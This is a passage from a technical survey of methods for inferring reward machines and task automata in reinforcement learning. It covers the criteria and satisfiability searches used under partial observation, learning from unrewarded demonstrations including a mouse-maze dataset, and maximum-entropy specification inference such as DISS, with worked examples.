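where the sum is over all recorded steps, u_t is the machine's node at step t and ℓ_t is the label. This is the same as maximising the probability of the data if every label in a prediction set is equally likely. A step whose successor is certain costs log 1 = 0.

In the cookie domain, the choice of machine matters when the agent leaves the hallway. Here are the prediction sets for the hallway label under the four-node machine:

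| Node | Labels that can follow | Number |
|---|---|---|
| no cookie | yellow; blue; red | 3 |
| cookie in either room | yellow; blue; blue with cookie; red; red with cookie | 5 |
| cookie in the red room | yellow; blue; red with cookie | 3 |
| cookie in the blue room | yellow; blue with cookie; red | 3 |

With one node, any of the five labels can follow each exit from the hallway, so each exit incurs a penalty of log 5, or about 1.61. The four-node machine reduces this to log 3, about 1.10, whenever the agent knows that there is no cookie or knows where it is. The machine that remembers the button and the searched rooms therefore scores better on the criterion, even though remembering them doesn't change which reward any label earns.

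Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a perfect machine, one that predicts as well as the whole history would, minimises this sum as the data grow without limit, provided the policy that collects the data gives every action some minimum probability. With little data, a machine can lower the sum by fitting chance patterns. Four nodes are enough for a perfect machine in the cookie domain, but on 1,000 random steps, raising the limit from five nodes to ten cut the lowest sum that the solvers found from 12.6 to 6.5. On a million steps, the same change cut it only from 26,462.6 to 26,461.7.

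The converse of the theorem is false, because a machine can minimise the sum without being perfect. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a force that usually pushes the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button that switches the force off. Pressing the button changes how likely each outcome is, but not which labels are possible, so remembering the press does not make the prediction sets smaller.

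The coffee task shows another gap in the criterion, which leaves out the rewards. In the three-cell office, the label after n is c or o whether or not the robot has coffee, so the two-node coffee machine scores no better than a one-node machine. The learner adds rewards only afterwards, by averaging what it received for each node and label. Treating the reward as an event, which Toro Icarte and colleagues note is always possible, fixes this. Then c, "o, paid" and "o, unpaid" can all follow n in the one-node machine, but only two of them can follow n at each node of the coffee machine.

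### Learning to act under partial observation

The agent first collects traces with a random policy, for 200,000 steps in the experiments, and infers an initial machine. It then learns a policy that depends on its current observation and node. If a label occurs outside the current prediction set, the agent adds the trace to its data and searches for a machine again. It adopts a new machine only if that machine has a lower objective value, and then it relearns the policy from scratch.

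To speed up the search, Toro Icarte and colleagues optionally delete immediate repetitions of a label from the traces, which shortens a million random steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000. This assumes that repetitions carry no information, which is false in the car task above, where stopping once at an intersection is correct but stopping twice is a violation.

Updating the tables for all nodes at once is also riskier here than in JIRP, where the agent sees everything and the node has no influence on what happens next in the environment. In the cookie domain, the node is correlated with hidden facts, so an agent that finds a cookie in the red room should not use this experience for the node "no cookie". Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore share an experience with another node only if the label is in that node's prediction set. This rules out impossible experiences but does not correct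 how often the possible ones occur. At the node "cookie in either room", the red room holds the cookie half the time. If most of the shared experiences come from the node "cookie in the red room", the agent will overestimate the chance of finding the cookie there.

The tests used three tasks, each with three rooms off a hallway and moves that fail 5% of the time:

- the cookie domain, with episodes of 5,000 steps;
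- a task in which a symbol, sometimes with an arrow, shows the agent which symbol to go to in another room;
- a task with two locked doors and two keys in random places, where the agent can carry only one key at a time.

The researchers compared their agent with four deep learning baselines. One saw the last ten observations, and the other three (A3C, ACER and PPO) used a recurrent neural network, which can in principle learn its own memory. All four also received the event labels. The agent with the learned machine reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close to one in the symbol task. On the keys task, the version that shared experience between nodes did considerably better than the one that didn't. The baselines beat a random policy but made little progress on any task. The comparison favoured them in one respect, because the researchers plotted the best of the baselines'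 runs (30 for each recurrent method) but the median of their own 30.

### Subgoal automata

Many tasks end in either success or failure. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) presents ISA, an algorithm for such tasks. Its automaton has one node for success and one for failure, and each transition carries a logical condition on events, such as "coffee and not office", which serves as a subgoal. The agent starts inferring automata only after it has reached the goal once. It then infers a new minimal automaton whenever the current one misclassifies an episode as successful, failed or unfinished. The agent loses its learned values each time the automaton changes, so it also gets a bonus for moving to a node closer to success. The bonus is the discounted rise in a score attached to each node, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

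Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared ISA with an agent that had the correct automaton from the start, a comparison missing from the tests of JIRP. On 100 random office grids, with 20,000 episodes on each, the two learned at similar speeds. ISA needed on average 6.6 example traces to find the automaton for delivering coffee, 34.5 for delivering coffee and mail, and 32.5 for visiting four places in order. Giving it only the relevant events in the coffee-and-mail task cut the number of examples by 46% and the time spent inferring automata by 92%. The experiments allowed only automata without cycles, which excludes the coffee machine with its repeated deliveries. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco and Law, 2020) extended the tests to continuous state spaces, where average rewards were again comparable to those with handmade automata.

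### Exploring before the first reward

All the reward-based methods need some reward before they can learn anything. In the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb ladders, use a rope and jump over a skull before it can pick up a key for 100 points, and random play almost never gets that far. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) infers the automaton from the order in which the player touches objects, so it can do this before any reward arrives. It uses a satisfiability search to find the smallest automaton consistent with the observed sequences. Since the sequences contain no negative cases, a one-node automaton that allows everything would fit, so the search also rejects automata that allow one object to directly follow another if that pair never occurred in the sequences. Each node has its own neural network to learn its values, and the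 agent gets a bonus whenever it touches an object for the first time in an episode.

In the game, DeepSynth learned to reach the key and open a door. The curves for earlier methods that infer reward machines, including those of Xu and colleagues and Toro Icarte and colleagues, stayed flat. The curve for DeepSynth without the bonus also stayed flat, so the automaton alone was not enough. Hasanbeig and colleagues also compared DeepSynth with a deep Q-network without memory on 22 smaller tasks. The network failed only on the ten tasks whose automaton has four or more nodes. On the other twelve, DeepSynth was faster in six and equally fast in six.

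Hasanbeig and colleagues also offer a proof that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof relies on a score like ISA's, which the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. But the agent never loses the DeepSynth bonus, because the object no longer counts as new by the time the agent leaves. If the bonus were large enough, the agent would therefore make detours to touch objects. In practice, the researchers rely on the game's rewards being much larger than the bonuses.

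### Recent work

Scaling remains difficult. *FORM* (2025), which learns machines whose transitions carry first-order logic formulas, reports that learning a machine with the kind of logic programming ISA uses quickly becomes infeasible as the number of nodes, alternative conditions or events grows. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) continues the work on partial observation by learning a transition machine alongside the reward machine.

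Randomly varying rewards are a problem for any learner that rejects its machine after one unexpected reward. Almost every episode contradicts the current machine, so the agent keeps inferring new machines and discarding its value estimates. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* calls several earlier methods for learning the temporal structure of rewards fragile for this kind of reason. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* addresses a different limitation by removing the need for a labelling function. Its algorithm learns the machine and the policy from states and rewards alone, and the researchers report that it trains effective policies.

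## Can the machine be recovered from behaviour when no rewards are shown?

Every learner so far has seen rewards, either in recorded traces or by earning them itself. A designer who watches a person do a task well sees only where the person was and what they did there, not the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from such behaviour. Its standard methods assume that the reward depends only on the current step. In the middle cell of the three-cell office, they would infer one fixed preference between left and right, although the best choice depends on whether the robot has coffee.

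Shehab and colleagues use this kind of variation to find the nodes. They first solved the problem for a learner that knows the demonstrator's policy for all histories up to some length. The journal version of their paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), extends the method to a finite set of demonstrations.

### A demonstrator with some randomness

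Recordings of an ordinary optimal policy leave out most histories, such as office visits without coffee. Shehab and colleagues therefore assume a demonstrator that gets a bonus for keeping its choices open. It maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [r_t + λ H(π(· | s_t, u_t))],

where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the action probabilities. The entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The number λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus.

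The optimal policy for this objective has a closed form, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive for ordinary decision processes. In the product process it is

π(a | s, u) = exp((Q(s, u, a) − V(s, u)) / λ), with V(s, u) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, u, a) / λ),

where the sum runs over the actions and Q(s, u, a) is the expected reward of the step plus γ times the expected V of the next pair. Every action has a positive probability, and a mistake is rarer the more it costs. As λ shrinks towards 0, the policy approaches the ordinary optimal one.

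In the three-cell office with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.2, these equations give V = 2.44 for the middle cell at u₀ and 2.99 at u₁. Without coffee, going left is worth 0.81 · 2.99 = 2.42 and going right 0.81 · 2.44 = 1.98. The difference of 0.44 is 2.2 times λ, so the odds of going left are e^2.2, or about 9 to 1. With coffee, the odds of going right are about 16 to 1. The robot goes left 90% of the time at u₀ and 6% of the time at u₁. With λ = 1, it would go left 60% and 36% of the time.

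### The prefix tree policy

The demonstrator knows its node and the observer doesn't. The observer can still sort the demonstrator's actions by the state and by the labels that came before. Shehab and colleagues call the result the prefix tree policy. It gives a distribution over actions for every attainable label history σ and every state s in which that history can end:

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u), where u is the node to which σ leads.

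In their setup the machine also reads the label of the starting state, so every history in the three-cell office begins with n. The two end cells offer only one action, so all the information lies in the middle cell:

| History | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| n | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| n, o, n | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| n, c, n | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| n, c, n, c, n | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| n, c, n, o, n | 0.90 | 0.10 |

### Why different actions imply different nodes

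The method relies on the lemma that if the demonstrator acts differently in the same state s after two histories, those histories lead to different nodes. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. If both histories led to the same node u, the action probabilities would be π(a | s, u) after either one, so the demonstrator would act the same way.

Behaviour can show that two histories need different nodes, but it cannot show that they share one, because a demonstrator may act the same way at two different nodes. The learner therefore again has to prefer machines with few nodes.

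The lemma's only assumption is that the demonstrator's actions depend on just the state and the node. The demonstrator doesn't need to be optimal, and the learner doesn't need to know how the environment behaves. The same reasoning helps in the cookie domain, where a one-node machine reproduces every reward. A demonstrator that follows the three-node machine goes from the same hallway to the yellow, blue or red room depending on its node, so a learner needs at least three nodes to match its actions.

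### From negative examples to a machine

Shehab and colleagues turn the search into a satisfiability problem, as Xu and colleagues did for reward traces, but without rewards to match. The only variables record which node each label leads to from each node. For each label ℓ, they form a matrix B_ℓ with a 1 in row i and column j if ℓ leads from node i to node j, and 0 otherwise. Each row must contain exactly one 1, so that the machine is deterministic and complete.

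Multiplying by these matrices traces a history through the machine. Let e₁ be the column vector with a 1 for the initial node and 0 elsewhere. For the history n, c, n, the product B_nᵀ B_cᵀ B_nᵀ e₁ has a single 1, at the node where the history ends. For every negative example, the formula requires the vectors of the two histories to have their 1s in different places. As before, the learner adds nodes until the solver finds a solution. A single negative example rules out the one-node machine.

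In the office table, three histories have a preference for left and two have a preference for right, and pairing each of the three with each of the two gives six negative examples. Two of the 64 two-node transition tables satisfy all six. One is the coffee machine. The other has the same transitions for c and o but switches nodes on every n, which does no harm because every second label in this office is an n.

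Shehab and colleagues call a machine non-stuttering if a label that leads into a node never leads out of it, so that immediately repeating a label changes nothing. Optionally requiring this property rules out the switching machine and keeps the coffee machine. The constraint suits tasks in which the time spent on a stage doesn't matter, so it doesn't suit the car task.

### Recovering the rewards

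The solver returns only the machine's transitions. With them, the learner knows the node after every history and can write down the demonstrator's policy on the product process. The remaining problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. For this step, the learner does need the environment's transition probabilities and the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal.

Cao and colleagues prove that a policy fixes the rewards only up to an arbitrary value function. Applied to the product process, their theorem reads

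reward of a at (s, u) = λ log π(a | s, u) + v(s, u) − γ E[v(s′, u′)],

where E is the expectation over the next pair (s′, u′). Any choice of the function v gives a reward under which π is optimal and v is its value. Because the logarithms are known numbers, these equations are linear in the unknown rewards and values. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, write out such a system for rewards that change over time. They consider it pointless to recover just any solution, and look for one that fits prior knowledge, such as the reward that changes least often.

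For reward machines, the extra knowledge is that a reward may depend only on the node and the label. Shehab and colleagues impose this on the equations using the linear-algebra method from *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024). In the three-cell office this leaves six equations, one for each action at each attainable pair of cell and node. The unknowns are six rewards and four values, so four choices are free. If the designer assumes that n never gives a reward and that every reward at u₀ is 0, those choices are fixed. The equations then give 0 for a second cup and 1 for a delivery, which are the true rewards.

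Different assumptions lead to different rewards. If the designer assumes that the rewards for n and o are always zero, the equations give 0.81 for picking up the first cup and −0.19 for picking up another. A robot with these rewards gets no reward for a delivery, but in every situation it goes left and right with exactly the same probabilities as the original.

### How long the histories must be

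A prefix tree policy covers infinitely many histories, but the learner can use only those up to some length l, which Shehab and colleagues call the depth. A machine that separates all negative examples up to depth 6 might fail on one of length 7. Their main theorem is that if the true machine has at most k nodes, a depth of |S| · k², where |S| is the number of states, is enough for the learned machine to induce the demonstrator's prefix tree policy for histories of every length.

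The proof cuts cycles out of long histories, much like the shorter argument for JIRP above, except that there are now two histories to shorten:

1. Suppose the learned machine separates all negative examples up to depth |S| · k² but fails on a longer one. Then there are histories σ and σ′ that end in the same state s, after which the demonstrator acts differently, and the learned machine leads both to the same node v.
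2. If σ has more than |S| · k² labels, some triple of state, true node and learned node occurs twice.
3. Cut out the steps between the two occurrences, which leaves a possible run that ends in the same triple as before. Repeat this until the history has at most |S| · k² labels, and do the same for σ′.
4. The shortened histories still end in s and at the same true nodes as the long ones, so the demonstrator still acts differently after them. They form a negative example within the depth that the learner used.
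5. The learned machine separates that example. But the shortened histories also both end at v, which is a contradiction.

The argument is enough to determine the transitions, but not to prove the theorem's further claim that the finished machine makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. That claim also assumes that suitable rewards exist for the transitions found, and they need not. Suppose a robot chooses once among four corridors, two behind red doors and two behind blue doors. Each colour has a short corridor and one that is a step longer, and all four end in the same room, which the robot never leaves. In the room, the robot gets a reward of 1 at every step if it came through a red door and 0 otherwise.

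The robot prefers the short red corridor to the long red one, and has no preference between the blue ones. It makes only this one real choice, so there are no negative examples and the search returns a one-node machine. With one node, the reward for reaching the room is the same whichever door the robot used. Any reward that makes the short red corridor better than the long one therefore also makes the short blue corridor better than the long blue one. No assignment of rewards to labels reproduces the robot's behaviour with one node, although a two-node machine can.

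Shehab and colleagues note that their procedure also works when the output may depend on states and actions as well as on the node and label. The difficulty does not arise in that case, because Cao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists.

### Tests with the exact policy

The bound on the depth is far too large to use directly. In the first test, a patrol task on a 4 by 4 grid, the robot has to visit four rooms A, B, C and D in order and sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. The true machine has four nodes, so the bound is 16 · 4² = 256. With four labels, a tree of that depth could have about 10¹⁵⁴ histories.

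Shehab and colleagues recovered the true machine at depth 6. They had the solver list every solution by adding a constraint after each one that the next must be different. It found six machines with four nodes, all of them the true machine under different node names, since the initial node is fixed and the other three can be named in 3 · 2 · 1 = 6 ways. The true machine always satisfies the constraints, so when only renamings of one machine are left, the learner can stop before reaching the depth in the theorem. This conclusion depends on the limit on the number of nodes, which the designer has to supply. In the three-cell office, where the theorem's depth is 12, histories of five labels are enough to single out the coffee machine among the non-stuttering machines with two nodes.

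| Task | States | Bound on depth | Depth used | Negative examples | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, non-stuttering | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Patrol, without that constraint | 16 | 256 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 s |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |
| Stacking blocks | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s |

The non-stuttering constraint lets the learner drop any negative example that differs from a shorter one only by immediate repetitions. Doing so cut solving time by several seconds, but most of the time saved was in writing the formula, which became orders of magnitude faster.

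The hallway version, on a 3 by 3 grid, puts a corridor labelled H between the rooms. The machine is the same as before except that it stays at the same node when it reads H. The learner still needed longer histories, because the shortest one that reaches the last node is now A, H, B, H, C instead of A, B, C. The necessary depth therefore depends on the environment as well as on the machine.

In the stacking task, a robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles and must produce three arrangements in a fixed order to earn a reward of 1. The solver found two machines with three nodes, both of which are the true machine with its nodes named differently. A variant with a forbidden arrangement had a solution smaller than the machine that generated the behaviour.

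### Telling a real difference from chance

Real demonstrations show only how often each action was taken. If a robot went left on 9 of 10 visits after one history and on 8 of 10 after another, the estimated probabilities differ, but its policy may be the same after both. Counting every such difference as a negative example would make almost all histories look distinct, and the search would return a separate node for each.

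Shehab and colleagues accept a negative example only if the difference is too large to be plausible as chance. Take two histories that end in the same state, and let g be the gap between the estimated action probabilities, added up over all actions. It lies between 0 and 2. If the true policies were equal, at least one of the two estimates would have to be off by g/2 or more. By a known inequality, the probability of this for an estimate from n visits is at most

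δ = (2^|A| − 2) · exp(−n (g/2)² / 2),

where |A| is the number of actions. The learner accepts the pair if the δ of the first history and the δ of the second add up to no more than a chosen error level α, in at least one state.

With four actions, 2^|A| − 2 is 14. For an estimated gap of 0.8, half the gap is 0.4, so each δ is 14 · exp(−0.08 n). If the learner has seen both histories n times in that state, the two δs sum to at most 0.05 when 28 · exp(−0.08 n) ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(560) / 0.08 ≈ 79.1. Each history must therefore have occurred there at least 80 times. A gap of 0.4 would require 317 visits per history, because halving the gap quadruples the bound on n.

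The demonstrator's randomness makes the rare histories occur at all, but it also makes the nodes look more alike. In the three-cell office, the gap between the rows for the histories n and n, c, n is 1.69 when λ = 0.2, and 13 visits to each history are enough at α = 0.05. When λ = 1, the gap is 0.49 and the learner needs 147 visits to each.

### Tolerating wrong negative examples

The error level applies to each comparison separately, but a learner compares every pair of histories in every state they share, so some negative examples will be wrong even at a strict level. The satisfiability search must satisfy every negative example, including the wrong ones. Suppose the histories n and n, o, n look different in the office by chance. No two-node machine can then satisfy all seven negative examples, so the learner adds a third node to record whether the robot has been to the office before.

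Shehab and colleagues replace the satisfiability problem with a weighted MAX-SAT problem. The hard constraints still require the machine to be deterministic, complete and non-stuttering, while the negative examples become soft constraints. For a given number of nodes, the solver looks for a machine that meets the hard constraints and satisfies as many negative examples as possible. In the office with the one wrong example, the coffee machine satisfies six of the seven, and every other non-stuttering machine with two nodes satisfies at most five.

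The drawback is that the learner no longer has a signal for when to add a node. There is a best machine for any number of nodes, and allowing more nodes never makes the best one worse. In the office example, a machine with three nodes can satisfy the wrong negative example along with the others. The limit on the number of nodes therefore has to be set some other way.

### Tests with demonstrations

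For the stacking task, Shehab and colleagues simulated demonstrations of 20 steps and counted how many three-node machines remained at α = 0.05:

| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 456 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

After 5,000 demonstrations, the learner had narrowed the candidates to the true machine and one wrong machine, each with two possible namings of its nodes. The wrong machine differs in one transition, moving from the third node back to the second on a label that should leave it at the third. The learner still had not ruled it out after 100,000 demonstrations. The number of negative examples had grown more than sixfold, but most of the new ones confirmed distinctions the learner had already made.

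The next test uses a simulated two-joint robot arm that must touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. The researchers first trained a neural network for 20 million steps to move the arm towards the current target, changing the target each time the arm reached it. They trained it without a reward machine, using the negative distance to the target as the reward. The network's demonstrations can still be used to find the transitions, because the lemma requires only that the demonstrator's actions depend on the state and the stage of the task.

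Shehab and colleagues divided the arm's continuous angles and speeds into about 17.4 million discrete states and allowed 25 combinations of torques as actions. With 25 actions, the factor in the test is about 34 million. At α = 0.001, the test would need about 50 visits to the same discrete state after each of two histories to tell them apart, even if the arm never took the same action after both. One million demonstrations of 160 steps provide only about nine visits per state on average, so most states can contribute nothing.

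At α = 0.001, the learner accepted 1,472 negative examples, of which 1.90% were wrong according to the true machine. At α = 0.00001, it accepted 40% fewer, 882, of which 1.36% (about twelve) were wrong. The ordinary satisfiability search had no solution at any level tested. The MAX-SAT version found four machines at each level, which were two distinct machines under two namings each. Shehab and colleagues got the same two when they used the true machine to delete the wrong examples. The wrong examples therefore did not affect the result here, and the learner could not settle on a single machine because the demonstrations lacked some correct negative examples.

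### The mice in the maze

The last test has no true machine to compare with. It uses data from an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which mice moved freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth has 127 positions, which serve as the states, and one of them has water. At each position a mouse can stay, go left, go right or turn back. Shehab and colleagues used 200 recorded paths of 22 steps each from the ten mice whose access to water had been restricted. They labelled the water w, the home position h and everywhere else i.

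With α = 0.001 and at most two nodes, the method returned a single machine, which the researchers consider consistent with how thirsty mice behaved. The firmest result is that a one-node machine did not fit. At some position, the mice chose differently after different label histories, and the difference passed a strict test. That test requires at least 20 visits after each history, even when the choices are completely different.

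Finding a unique machine is weaker evidence than it may seem. With two nodes and three labels, there are only 27 non-stuttering transition tables, so the data had to rule out only 26 others. When the researchers allowed three nodes, they recovered more than one machine.

The recovered rewards fit the mice's behaviour poorly. About 92% of the action probabilities estimated from the recordings were zero, which the entropy-regularised model does not allow, so Shehab and colleagues raised every probability to at least 0.05 before solving for the rewards. The policy that follows from the recovered rewards was 2.66 from the mice's policy, only about a tenth closer than a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, which was 2.97 away. For one of the three-node machines the distance was 2.71. They acknowledge that rewards of the required form need not exist for an arbitrary policy, and that real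 data seldom fit the model.

The recordings also cannot show what kind of memory the two nodes represent. A mouse that has drunk may act differently because it is less thirsty, a current bodily state that the list of positions omits. Pooling ten mice could also produce two nodes even if no mouse remembered anything, because if some mice visit the water more often and prefer different turns, the label history partly identifies the mouse.

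## How are task automata inferred from a few demonstrations?

The method of Shehab and colleagues needs many visits to the same state after each history, but a designer may have only five or ten recordings of a large task. In that case, the designer can assume a model of how someone pursuing a given task would act, and score each candidate automaton by how probable it makes the recordings. Even a single odd step is then evidence, because the model gives its probability under every candidate. However, the result depends on the model and on which candidates the designer includes.

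Most of this work concerns tasks that a run either fulfils or fails. The automaton accepts or rejects each finished run, like a reward machine that gives 1 at the end of an accepted run and 0 otherwise. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, call the set of accepted runs a specification. They prefer specifications to numerical rewards because a designer can combine two of them simply with "and". In their example, a robot has to reach a charging tile without touching lava. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning produced a reward that led the robot safely to a charger, but after one charging tile was removed, the same reward led it through the lava.

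### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

Take a candidate specification φ. Let p be the fraction of the demonstrator's runs that satisfy it, and q the probability that a robot choosing its actions uniformly at random would satisfy it in the same number of steps. Many distributions over runs have the success rate p. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that is otherwise as random as possible. It gives a run ξ the probability

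c · w(ξ) / Z if ξ satisfies φ, and w(ξ) / Z if it does not,

where w(ξ) is the product of the environment's transition probabilities along the run. The constants c and Z follow from the success rate. Let W₁ be the sum of w over all runs that satisfy φ, and W₀ the sum over all others.

1. The probabilities add up to 1, so Z = c W₁ + W₀.
2. The satisfying runs have total probability p, so c W₁ / Z = p and W₀ / Z = 1 − p.
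3. Hence c / Z = p / W₁ and 1 / Z = (1 − p) / W₀.
4. Under random actions every action sequence is equally likely, so ξ has probability w(ξ) / (W₁ + W₀), and q = W₁ / (W₁ + W₀).

Putting these together, the probability of a run is its probability under random actions, multiplied by p/q if it satisfies φ and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. For N demonstrations, the logarithm of the likelihood, relative to random behaviour, is

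N [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins with success rates p and q. It is 0 when the demonstrator succeeds as often as chance would. It is also the same for a specification and its opposite, since swapping success and failure only swaps the two terms. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore rule out every candidate that the demonstrations satisfy less often than chance would.

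Suppose ten demonstrations all satisfy two candidates, A and B, and random actions satisfy A half the time and B a tenth of the time. With p = 1, the score is 10 ln(1/q), which is 6.9 for A and 23.0 for B. That makes B 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, times as likely as A. If every run that satisfies B also satisfies A, a demonstrator who only cared about A would satisfy B by accident one time in five, so the chance of doing so in all ten demonstrations would be 1 in 5¹⁰.

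The score tolerates mistakes in the demonstrations, and the learner doesn't need to be told which runs failed. If only nine of the ten demonstrations satisfied B, its score would be 17.6. If only six did, it would be 7.5, which is still higher than A's score.

### The automaton that memorises the demonstrations

The same arithmetic gives a high score to a useless specification, one that accepts only the demonstrated runs and would reject every new way of doing the task. Suppose each run consists of ten moves with four options each, in a deterministic environment. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible runs, so a specification that accepts only the ten demonstrated runs has q = 10/4¹⁰ and a score of 115.6. This makes it about 10⁴⁰ times as likely as B. More demonstrations help slowly, because a specification that accepts only the demonstrated runs keeps an advantage until they cover most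 of the roughly 105,000 runs that B allows.

Something other than the likelihood has to exclude this candidate. One option is a prior, which assigns each candidate a probability before the learner sees any data, with lower probabilities for larger automata. An automaton that memorises ten typical runs of this length needs about 75 nodes. If the prior divides the probability by e for every node, the penalty of about 75 is smaller than the gain of 92.6 over B, so the memorising automaton still scores higher. If the prior divides by 10 for every node, B scores clearly higher. With so few demonstrations, the choice between them depends on the strength of the penalty.

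The other option is to consider only candidates that cannot memorise the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote a small grammar that generates 930 specifications about coloured tiles from phrases such as "always", "at least once" and "since". Their robot started with the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava. It had to infer from five demonstrations that, after stepping in water, it must visit a drying tile before recharging.

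Scoring a candidate requires q, which is slow to compute. The researchers reduce this work by recording which specifications imply which others. If two candidates accept the same demonstrations and one is contained in the other, the smaller has the lower q and so the higher score, and the learner can skip the larger. (The inequality is reversed in the paper's lemma but correct in the proof and the algorithm.) The search computed q for 172 of the 930 candidates, took about 95 seconds, and returned exactly the missing rule. This result is better evidence for the search than for the likelihood, because the researchers had put the right answer into a class that contained no memorising candidates.

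### Allowing for luck

The formula raises the probability of every successful run by the same factor, including runs that succeeded by luck. Suppose a robot chooses once between a safe corridor, which always leads to the goal, and a slippery one, which does so half the time. If the robot reaches the goal in 95% of its runs, it must be choosing the slippery corridor 10% of the time. With q = 0.75, the formula instead implies that it chooses the slippery corridor 37% of the time and reaches the goal in 86% of those runs, as if it could control whether it slips.

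Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, correct this by maximising only the randomness of the actions, given what the robot has seen so far, while keeping chance events at their true probabilities. This gives the demonstrator that Shehab and colleagues assume, with λ = 1, no discounting, and a single reward θ at the end of a successful run. The learner computes this demonstrator's values backwards from the end of a run and adjusts θ until the modelled success rate matches the observed one.

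The values depend on the entire run so far, so the number of cases grows exponentially with the run's length. Ten steps, with four moves and two possible outcomes per move, give 8¹⁰, or about a billion, complete runs. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia store the tree of runs as a binary decision diagram, which merges branches with identical futures and skips choices that make no difference. They prove that the diagram's size grows at most linearly with the length of the run. In their test on an 8 by 8 grid, every diagram had at most 1,913 nodes and took at most two seconds to build.

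The test used the recharging task with six demonstrations, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The scores are logarithms of the likelihood relative to random behaviour:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Anything counts as success | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
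| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task is about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up, in spite of the failed run.

Another test used a single recording in which the robot heads for a charging tile, wind blows it off course, and it fails. The older formula doesn't account for where the robot was heading. It multiplies the probability of a failed run by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is smallest for the tasks that are hardest to satisfy by accident. With p fixed at 0.9, it ranked the true task below both of its parts and below the candidate that accepts everything. Under the causal version, the true task was more than three times as likely as any of these.

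The methods in both papers score a predefined list of candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to find good candidates and how to set the prior, which they consider essential for learning from one or two demonstrations.

### Demonstration Informed Specification Search

Searching for a task automaton is hard because there are infinitely many automata, and they have no continuous parameters that a learner could adjust gradually to improve the score. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) turns this search into a problem that automaton learners can already solve, which is finding a small automaton that accepts certain runs and rejects others. Its algorithm, DISS, generates the accepted and rejected runs itself.

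Suppose a robot on the tile grid slips into water, goes out of its way to a drying tile, and then heads towards a charger, where the recording stops. The current candidate is "recharge and avoid lava". One round of DISS goes as follows:

1. A planner computes how a demonstrator with the candidate task would act. DISS needs only the planner's probabilities, so any program that supplies them will do. The surprise of the recording is minus the logarithm of its probability. Here it is high, because a robot that only wants to recharge would usually go straight from the water to the charger.
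2. At every point where a run could depart from the recording, DISS calculates how the surprise would change if departing there became more valuable. At the turn towards the drying tile the derivative is positive, and larger than at any other point. The recording would therefore be less surprising if going straight to the charger were worth less.
3. DISS samples a run from the planner that departs at this point and that the candidate accepts, such as the direct route to the charger. It then reverses the verdict and lists the run as rejected.
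4. An automaton learner based on satisfiability solving enumerates the 20 smallest automata that agree with all the listed verdicts, and DISS picks one at random, with smaller ones more likely.
5. DISS compares the new automaton with the old one and keeps one of them for the next round.

At the first choice in a single recording, the derivative in step 2 equals the probability that the modelled demonstrator would have departed from it there. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues draw two rules of thumb from the general formula. Options that the demonstrator passed up should become less valuable, and outcomes that its chosen actions might have led to, but didn't, should become more valuable, so that those actions look less risky. To make an outcome more valuable, DISS takes a run that the candidate rejects and lists it as accepted.

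The comparison in step 5 uses an "energy", which is the length of the automaton's description plus the surprise of the recordings. The description length serves as the prior and penalises memorising. DISS always keeps a new automaton with lower energy. To avoid getting stuck early, it sometimes keeps one with higher energy, but does so less often as the search goes on. Every ten rounds it returns to one of the best candidates so far.

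The labels DISS invents can be wrong when two actions have the same effect, as when a robot in a corner can push against either of two walls. If the demonstrator pushed against one wall, DISS may treat pushing against the other as a departure and label a run that is effectively the same as rejected. The researchers propose treating all actions in the recording as equivalent until some candidate gives them different values.

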